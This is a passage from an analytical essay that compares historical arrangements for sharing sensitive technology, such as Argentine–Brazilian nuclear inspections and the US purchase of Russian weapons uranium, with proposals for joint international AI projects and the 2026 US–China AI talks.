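Another weakness of this arrangement is that accounting can reveal a gap in the records but is much less likely to reveal a secret plant that never appears in them. International ownership under the Baruch Plan was meant to remove this weakness.

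The agreement also came late in the reconciliation. The two countries had settled a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná river in 1979, and military rule had ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. Their presidents began to visit each other's nuclear sites in 1987. Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues (2024), who work for ABACC, describe the agency as the result of this confidence-building. The inspections probably helped to keep the old rivalry from returning, but they do not show that active rivals would accept similar inspections.

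Argentina and Brazil also wanted to satisfy outsiders. Both had long refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and suppliers were reluctant to sell them advanced technology. Inspecting each other let them reassure the world through a system they had designed themselves. The nuclear-powered submarine that Brazil's navy is building may be a harder test of that system. The four-way agreement allows special procedures for submarine fuel, so ABACC and the IAEA may have to account for enriched uranium that inspectors cannot reach for long periods while it is at sea.

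### Russian warhead uranium in American power stations

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian nuclear weapons, once Russia had diluted it into reactor fuel. The two governments made the deal amid fears that Russia's huge stocks of weapons uranium could fall into the wrong hands, according to RFE/RL. The payments also gave Russia an incentive to dismantle warheads, according to The Moscow Times' *Final Uranium Fuel From Russia Arrives in U.S* (2013). The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013.

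Russian plants diluted the weapons uranium by turning the metal into a gas and mixing it with uranium containing only about 1.5 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. One tonne of weapons uranium contains about 900 kilograms of uranium-235. Adding 28 tonnes of the weaker material, which contain another 420 kilograms, makes 29 tonnes of fuel at about 4.6 per cent, a concentration that works in a power station but not in a bomb. The quantities delivered match this ratio. Power Magazine gives a total of 9,630 cylinders, and if each held about 1.5 tonnes of uranium, they contained some 14,400 tonnes, or 29 times the original 500.

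American experts watched the processing in Russian plants, took measurements with their own equipment and checked Russian records. They had made 359 visits by June 2013, about 20 a year, according to a US government release carried in Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete* (2013). Russian monitors visited American plants in return.

The figure both governments cited most often for the programme, 20,000 warheads, was calculated from the weight of the uranium, not from a count of warheads. The US release equates 30 tonnes of weapons uranium with about 1,200 weapons, or 25 kilograms each, and at that rate 500 tonnes is equivalent to 20,000. The IAEA also uses 25 kilograms as the amount from which someone might make a bomb, but it counts only the uranium-235. By that measure, 500 tonnes at 90 per cent would be enough for 18,000. Real warheads contain differing amounts, and American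 monitors did not watch Russia take them apart. The figure is therefore a fair guide to how much bomb material the programme removed, but not to how many weapons Russia scrapped.

This programme involved far more bomb material than any other case. The two largest nuclear powers turned the core material of their weapons into fuel, and each let the other's experts into its plants to check. The programme continued after the American–Russian rivalry resumed in 2007 and after Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. The United States also came to depend on it. Federal officials said the fuel had supplied nearly 10 per cent of American electricity for 15 years, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Final milestone in U.S.-Russian partnership converting nuclear warheads into fuel* (2013).

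However, disposing of a surplus is different from sharing a capability. A state can sell weapons uranium that it does not need for its warheads without becoming weaker, but it would give up power over its own defence if it let the buyer help run its enrichment plants or decide when to use its remaining warheads. Russia kept several hundred tonnes of weapons uranium and sole control of its thousands of warheads and the plants that could enrich more uranium. The United States received fuel and a record of how Russia had made it, but no bomb designs and no say over the Russian arsenal.

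Like the American payments to Russia's space industry in the same years, the purchase was partly a way to keep something dangerous out of other hands. The uranium had little military value to the United States, which already had a large arsenal, and Russia lost little by selling it because it had too many warheads.

### How the four cases compare

| | German–Soviet schools | Coal and Steel Community | Argentina and Brazil | Uranium purchase |
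|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were they rivals then? | Ideological enemies, but both planned mainly against Poland | Until 1955 by Miller's table, though West Germany had no army | Not since 1985 | Not at the signing, but again from 2007 |
| What did they pool? | Training, test sites and know-how | Regulation of prices, investment and output | Records and access to plants | 500 tonnes of surplus uranium |
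| Who was in command? | Each army, over its own men and weapons | The High Authority, with a Council veto on emergency limits | Each country, over its own plants | Each country, over its own plants and weapons |
| What could a party leave with? | Everything it had learned | Its own mines and mills, though the treaty had no exit clause | Its own plants and uranium | Its remaining stock, but not what it had sold |
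| What was sole possession worth? | A great deal to two armies that later fought | A great deal in a long war, less in a nuclear one | A great deal, if it led to a bomb | Little to states with thousands of warheads |
| Did they share control? | No | Yes, in part | No | No |

The most common condition is the defeat or collapse of one party. Germany had lost a world war before both of its arrangements, and the Soviet Union had just broken up when Russia agreed to sell its uranium. Argentina is a partial exception. It lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, which helped end military rule, but Brazil had not defeated it and could not dictate terms.

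A shared outside threat was important to both European cases. Germany and the Soviet Union both resented Poland and France, while France and West Germany both feared the Soviet Union. Argentina and Brazil had no common enemy, and the closest thing to one in the uranium purchase was whoever might steal the uranium. Relations had clearly improved before the South American agreement and the uranium purchase, but France and West Germany were only beginning to reconcile when Schuman made his offer, which he meant to speed up the process. Only the uranium purchase involved a surplus.

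These conditions help explain the successes but do not guarantee them. This section includes only cases in which the parties reached an agreement, so it cannot show how often the same conditions failed to produce one. The launch-data centre and the RAMOS satellites also followed a thaw at a time when Russia was weak, but neither project went into operation. None of the four cases involves two undefeated states that were preparing to fight each other and gave up sole control of a technology that might have decided the outcome.

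The German–Soviet schools are the hardest case for the claim that rivals share only low-stakes projects. The stakes were high, so the claim can be true only if the two states were not rivals between 1925 and 1933. They probably were not under a strict definition based on military planning, but they were under a looser one that includes ideological hostility and fear of what the other might become. War plans could settle part of the argument, because the two states would be rivals even under the strict definition if the Red Army was seriously preparing to fight Germany while it trained German pilots at Lipetsk. German records are thin because, according to Speidel's editor, the participants destroyed most of their papers as they went along.

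The German–Soviet case is consistent with a narrower claim, that rivals do not share control of decisive technology, since each side kept full command of its own forces. The Coal and Steel Community is harder to reconcile with that claim, because the High Authority could overrule a French or German firm against the wishes of the firm's government. Defending the claim requires arguing either that a country under occupation was not a rival or that steel was no longer decisive in the atomic age. The first argument is stronger, because West Germany could not have gone to war with France in 1951 whatever happened to its steel.

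## What these precedents can tell us about joint AI projects

Since 2023, researchers have drafted several plans for governments to develop advanced AI together, and many of them cite the space station, ITER or CERN, usually because of cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that all three projects needed more capital than a university, or even some countries, could raise alone. The computing clusters that train the largest AI models may come to need just as much. The comparison of costs is fair, but it doesn't show whether rivals could share control of the resulting AI.

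### Which precedents the proposals use

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues considered four possible bodies. One was an AI Safety Project, modelled on ITER and CERN, that would bring leading researchers together to study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. Ho and colleagues expected governments such as those of the United States and Britain to lead the project and membership to widen later, but did not say whether China would belong. Another body would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it. For this body, they cited the international authority at the centre of the Baruch Plan, and added that the body might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends.

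Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing. They suggested that the United States and China could champion it, perhaps at a neutral site such as Singapore, but left political feasibility aside. They cited CERN and ITER as bodies that control a technology by concentrating it in one place, and wrote that no single nation could replicate ITER. But China is now building a smaller reactor that will burn the same fuel, and ITER's members all kept their own programmes. The failed Baruch Plan is a closer precedent for a monopoly.

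Later authors have been more cautious about China. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) notes that CERN, ITER and the space station had few military uses, whereas advanced AI has many and is easy to steal. Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" and prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The United States leads that programme, and its allies get technology and contracts partly according to what they pay.

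*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a strategically important technology together. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. The Soviet Union stayed outside and set up a small rival system in 1971, so Intelsat is good evidence that allies can cooperate on such a technology but weak evidence that rivals can.

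Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

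The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. China alone could not block a major decision, even if it bought the whole 23 per cent set aside for later members. In ITER, by contrast, China can veto a new Director-General or a larger total budget.

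However, ITER's rules would be hard to copy in a fast-moving field. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, observes that states readily accept unanimity but then find it hard to get anything done. ITER's members took 18 months to choose a site.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the space station and ITER as cases of rivals pooling costs, but its aim is to find safety research that the United States and China could share without much risk. It does not propose that the two countries build AI together.

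| Proposal | Main precedent | Is China a member? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | ITER and CERN | Not specified |
| Single world consortium (Hausenloy and colleagues) | CERN and ITER | Yes, perhaps as a leader |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | F-35 fighter | No |
| "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | Intelsat | Invited, but not as a founder |
| Shared safety research (Bucknall and colleagues) | Cold War work on verification | Yes, as a research partner |

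Belfield's and Forethought's plans for building advanced AI therefore rely on projects among allies.

### Can partners divide the work at an interface?

In 1972 the Apollo and Soyuz engineers learned most of what they needed to know about each other's docking gear from four sheets of drawings. The work of training an AI model can't be divided at such a simple interface. Developers run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does. A partner learns the method by helping to choose the data, write the code or work out why a training run failed.

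Testing is easier to separate from the underlying technology, because an outsider can send a model questions and study the answers without seeing its weights. Ho and colleagues think this is enough for some research, such as designing tests of dangerous abilities. Research into how a model works internally needs the weights, though perhaps only those of an older model. Sharing answers still carries a risk that docking with an Apollo spacecraft did not, because a partner can use them to train its own model to imitate the one being tested.

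Partners could also supply electricity, buildings or chips, much as ITER's members contribute finished parts. A government that supplied only these would learn little about how to train AI models, and it might not accept that for long. ITER's members accepted higher costs so that several of them could learn to make the same components, and partners in an AI project would probably demand a similar chance to learn.

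### Copying the weights

A space station module is a single object, and its owner would notice if it were gone. A model's weights are a computer file that can be copied. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about four and a half hours.

Argentine and Brazilian inspectors look for missing uranium by comparing how much a plant should hold with how much it does hold. The same check at a data centre would not detect the theft of an AI model, because copying the model leaves the original in place.

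Hausenloy and colleagues would rely on secrecy, with isolated computers, background checks and scientists who each see only part of the work. They point out that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret although 130,000 people worked on it. The public did not find out, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which copied it for its first nuclear test in 1949.

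Forethought suggests that, "if technically feasible", the weights be encrypted and each founder given part of the key, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, so the scheme would also depend on chips that keep the weights hidden from whoever owns the building. If someone extracted a usable copy, the divided key would no longer protect it.

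### Dependence through chips, data centres and keys

The space station's partners stayed together partly because they depended on each other every day. Belfield describes two features of future chips that might create a similar dependence. With remote enforcement, a chip needs regular digital permission from another party and slows down or stops without it. With multiparty control, the chips for a large training run start only after every party has approved the job.

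Multiparty control would meet the definition of shared control, because no party could use those chips for such a run without the others' consent. No part of the space station comes as close to meeting that definition. But Belfield wrote in July 2025 that these features still needed research, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that any system for checking how chips are used would have to withstand physical tampering.

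The dependence would also be more one-sided than that between the space station's partners. Several steps in making advanced chips each rely on a single company, based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. Washington and its partners could therefore cut off China's supply, while China has no equivalent control over chipmaking. China's position would be more like NASA's in the years when its astronauts could reach the station only by Soyuz, and NASA paid Russia for seats until it had a replacement. Belfield thought China was years, if not decades, from making such chips by itself, but each threat to its supply gives it more reason to try.

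Without remote enforcement, chips keep working after the supplier quarrels with the buyer. Similarly, when Russia stopped selling rocket engines in 2022, the main American buyer already had all the RD-180s it needed.

Forethought proposes putting half of the project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. This is partly to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has succeeded. But shutting down a data centre would not delete copies of the model stored elsewhere, and the engineers would still know how they trained it.

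### A project split like the space station

If the United States and China trained one model together, they could divide it as the International Space Station's partners divided the station. A large model consists of layers that pass numbers from one to the next. Chinese data centres could hold the first half of the layers and American ones the second, with each side keeping its half secret. Neither half could answer a question alone, so either government could stop the model, but neither could take it over.

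The distance between the two halves of the model would slow it down. A signal takes roughly a twentieth of a second to cross the Pacific by cable, and the model has to finish each fragment of a word, which requires a round trip, before it starts the next. Unless engineers found a way around the delay, the model could produce only about ten fragments a second for any one user. The partners would be tempted to put both halves in one building, where the host could try to copy them.

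Suppose training took 120 days, the United States supplied three-quarters of the chips, and the partnership then breaks up. Each side keeps its half of the weights, the chips on its territory, the training code and the staff who know how to use it. To get a working model, each side has to train new layers to replace the missing half. Assume this takes half as much computing as the original run.

| Situation at the break-up | Working American model | Working Chinese model | Who leads |
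|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves still secret | After 80 days | After 240 days | United States, by 160 days |
| Both halves still secret, but equal chips | After 120 days | After 120 days | Nobody |
| Each side has copied the other's half | At once | At once | Nobody |
| Only China has copied the other half | After 80 days | At once | China, by 80 days |
| Both halves secret, and the United States can switch off chips in China | After 80 days | Once China finds other chips | United States, probably by more than 160 days |

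The numbers are invented, and retraining half a model might take more or less computing, but the contrast with the station does not depend on the exact figures. If Russia left the station, it would keep modules that it could not fly separately, and it would have to wait until its own station was ready. A partner that left the AI project would keep the method and could have a working model again within months.

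A joint AI project is at risk when the two sides are in unequal positions, either because only one has a copy of the model or because one has more chips to retrain and run it. Copying doesn't always make the project unstable, since neither side gains a better model by leaving if both have a complete copy.

In the race example at the start, a state preferred to leave the joint project if it put its chance of winning above 62.5 per cent. A government with three-quarters of the chips might well put its chances that high. With equal chips and equal copies, the odds would be closer to even, and both sides would have reason to stay.

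How much a 160-day lead matters depends on what AI can do in that time. Forethought considers two views that American leaders might hold. One is that AI matters about as much as electricity or the internet, in which case a few months would change little, as with fusion. The other is that AI might improve itself so quickly that training methods become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, in which case a few months might decide the contest.

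Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to hold something like the first view. But it thinks an international project is more likely if they hold the second, because allies would then fear being shut out. This reasoning may apply to allies, but rivals would find it hardest to trust each other in those circumstances.

### Where the precedents give more support

The precedents are more encouraging for joint work on checking agreements. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of using seismic measurements to check compliance with a 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests. The two countries continued to compete in nuclear weapons.

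Bucknall and colleagues add two more cases in which the sides could limit what they revealed. In the early 1960s, they write, the United States shared the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Open Skies Treaty later let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution.

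They then compare four kinds of AI safety research. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting accidents, than on shared infrastructure or joint testing. A protocol can codify what both sides already know. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might reveal secrets about such weapons, and rivals could use shared computers to build more capable AI.

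Verification has risks too. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, and a partner might hide a flaw in a jointly designed checking system to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. The mutual inspections by Argentina and Brazil are a better precedent for verification than the space station, although the two countries were no longer rivals when they agreed to them.

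### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed under President Trump. He and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, but the two sides signed nothing, and by September the American chips licensed for sale to China were still not reaching China, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). That month, US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, which overlooks the Geneva talks.

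Xi's state visit to Washington at the end of September produced the clearest commitments. The two governments set up a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". In its account of the talks, China added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

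Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence without defining it.

These commitments provide for talks, warnings and perhaps common limits, but not joint development. Each country keeps its own models, chips and laboratories. BigGo Finance reports that the United States even tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

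The closest precedent for the incident channel is the launch-data centre. Clinton and Yeltsin announced it in 1998, before their officials had settled the details, and it never opened. The September texts likewise contain a promise of a channel but no definition of what counts as an incident.
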